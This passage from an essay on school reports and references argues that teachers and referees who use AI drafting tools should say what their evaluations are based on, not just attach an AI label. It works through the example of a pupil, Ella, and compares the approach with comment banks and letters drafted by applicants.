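Disclosing what a report is based on gives the reader more useful information. Suppose Ella's report says that her teacher has taught her for three hours a week since September, that her grade comes from two tests, and that the teacher hasn't assessed her practical work separately. Her parents then know that the B doesn't reflect a year of laboratory work, and they can ask why nobody assessed her practicals. If the report also describes her practical work as "particularly strong", they will see that something is wrong even if they know nothing about chatbots.

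A school can check much of this against records it already keeps, such as the timetable and the markbook, without having to detect AI. It couldn't check a claim such as "I often saw Ella help her partner" this way. But giving a false basis is riskier than leaving out a label, because the evaluator has to make a specific claim that a colleague or the subject might be able to disprove.

Referees who admit that they barely know an applicant may harm the applicant's chances, as the economics admissions data suggest. If disclosing the basis for a reference were voluntary, they would therefore be tempted to exaggerate or stay silent. The university or employer can remedy this by requiring every referee to say how they know the applicant, for how long, and which of their statements come from someone else. A missing answer would then be noticeable. Emergency medicine's standard letter already includes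 questions about the writer's sources.

Some applicants would still be worse off. A pupil at a large school may have no teacher who knows them well, and a form that reveals this could make an existing disadvantage more visible. Filling the gap with a chatbot's guesses would help that pupil only by misleading the university, and it would equally help pupils whose teachers could have known more. It would be fairer for admissions staff to treat a teacher's limited knowledge as missing evidence rather than as a bad sign about the applicant.

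The extra work is modest for school reports. Most pupils in a class have the same teacher, lessons and tests, so a teacher with five classes could write five statements of basis and adjust them for the few pupils who joined late or missed a test. The teacher should write these statements without AI, because a chatbot that invents a practical could also invent a year of classroom observation.

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers use such statements. Parents may skip them, and admissions officers may give too much weight to how long a referee has known an applicant. A school could test this cheaply by giving parents the same invented report with and without a statement of its basis, then asking which claims they would rely on.

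### What about comment banks and letters that applicants draft?

Teachers have copied from comment banks for decades without telling parents. Managers start from templates, and some busy referees ask applicants to draft their own letters. If none of these people had to disclose their methods, critics may reasonably ask why AI users should.

A teacher who picks "works well independently" from a list without thinking about the child has no more evidence for it than one who accepts the same phrase from a chatbot. It would be odd to require a label from only the teacher who used the chatbot, and this is a good objection to a special label for AI.

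That objection is much weaker against a rule that writers disclose the basis for their statements, because the rule can cover all of these methods. A teacher using a comment bank can say what they observed. A referee who signs an applicant's draft can say which achievements they know about directly and which they took from the applicant. Universities have good reason to want this, since they may think they are reading an independent judgement when the applicant wrote the praise.

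These practices also weren't necessarily harmless just because people never disclosed them. An applicant who drafts their own letter may describe events accurately, because they were there, but still mislead the reader about what the referee thinks. A chatbot's draft may express a high opinion of the applicant that the referee sincerely shares, but it often supports that opinion with details nobody witnessed.

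A specific detail used to be better evidence that the writer remembered the person than a stock phrase was, because most people who made up a detail would have known they were lying. With a chatbot, an invented detail can reach the reader without the evaluator intending to deceive anyone. Readers therefore need a statement of what an evaluation is based on more than they did when teachers had only a comment bank.

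### The rules in three cases

The table applies each rule to three ways of producing Ella's comment.

| How the teacher uses AI | Adopting every sentence | AI label | Statement of basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the grammar of a comment the teacher wrote | Check that the meaning hasn't changed | "AI helped to write this" | "Three hours a week since September; two tests" |
| Drafts from five dated notes | Check each sentence against the notes | "AI helped to write this" | The same, plus "I noted two moments in class" |
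| Drafts from Ella's name and grade | Delete everything except the grade, unless the teacher remembers more | "AI helped to write this" | "I am relying on Ella's grade alone" |

The label is the same in all three rows, but the reader has different reasons for concern in each. Labelling grammar help does more harm than good. A teacher who writes in a second language would lose trust for correcting a few verbs, and the parents would learn nothing about the evidence. The teacher should still reread the result, because a small edit can turn "sometimes helps" into "helps".

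When the writer has full notes, the most useful thing to disclose is what they contain. Ella's parents should know that the teacher recorded her silence only once. An employee should know whether a manager's judgement comes from watching their work or from reading other people's records. A manager who drafts from records can write "this review draws on meeting notes and feedback from two colleagues since January" but shouldn't write "I have seen" about things that only those colleagues saw. If the employer's tool is high-risk under the AI Act, from December 2027 the employer will also have to tell the employee about it.

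When the teacher supplies only a name and a grade, a label could make matters worse, because the teacher could comply with the rule, leave in all the invented details and feel that they had been honest. A statement of basis makes this much harder, because few teachers would write that they were relying on the grade alone and then leave in a sentence about how kind Ella is to her lab partners. They would have to delete the sentence, remember something that supports it or find out whether it is true.
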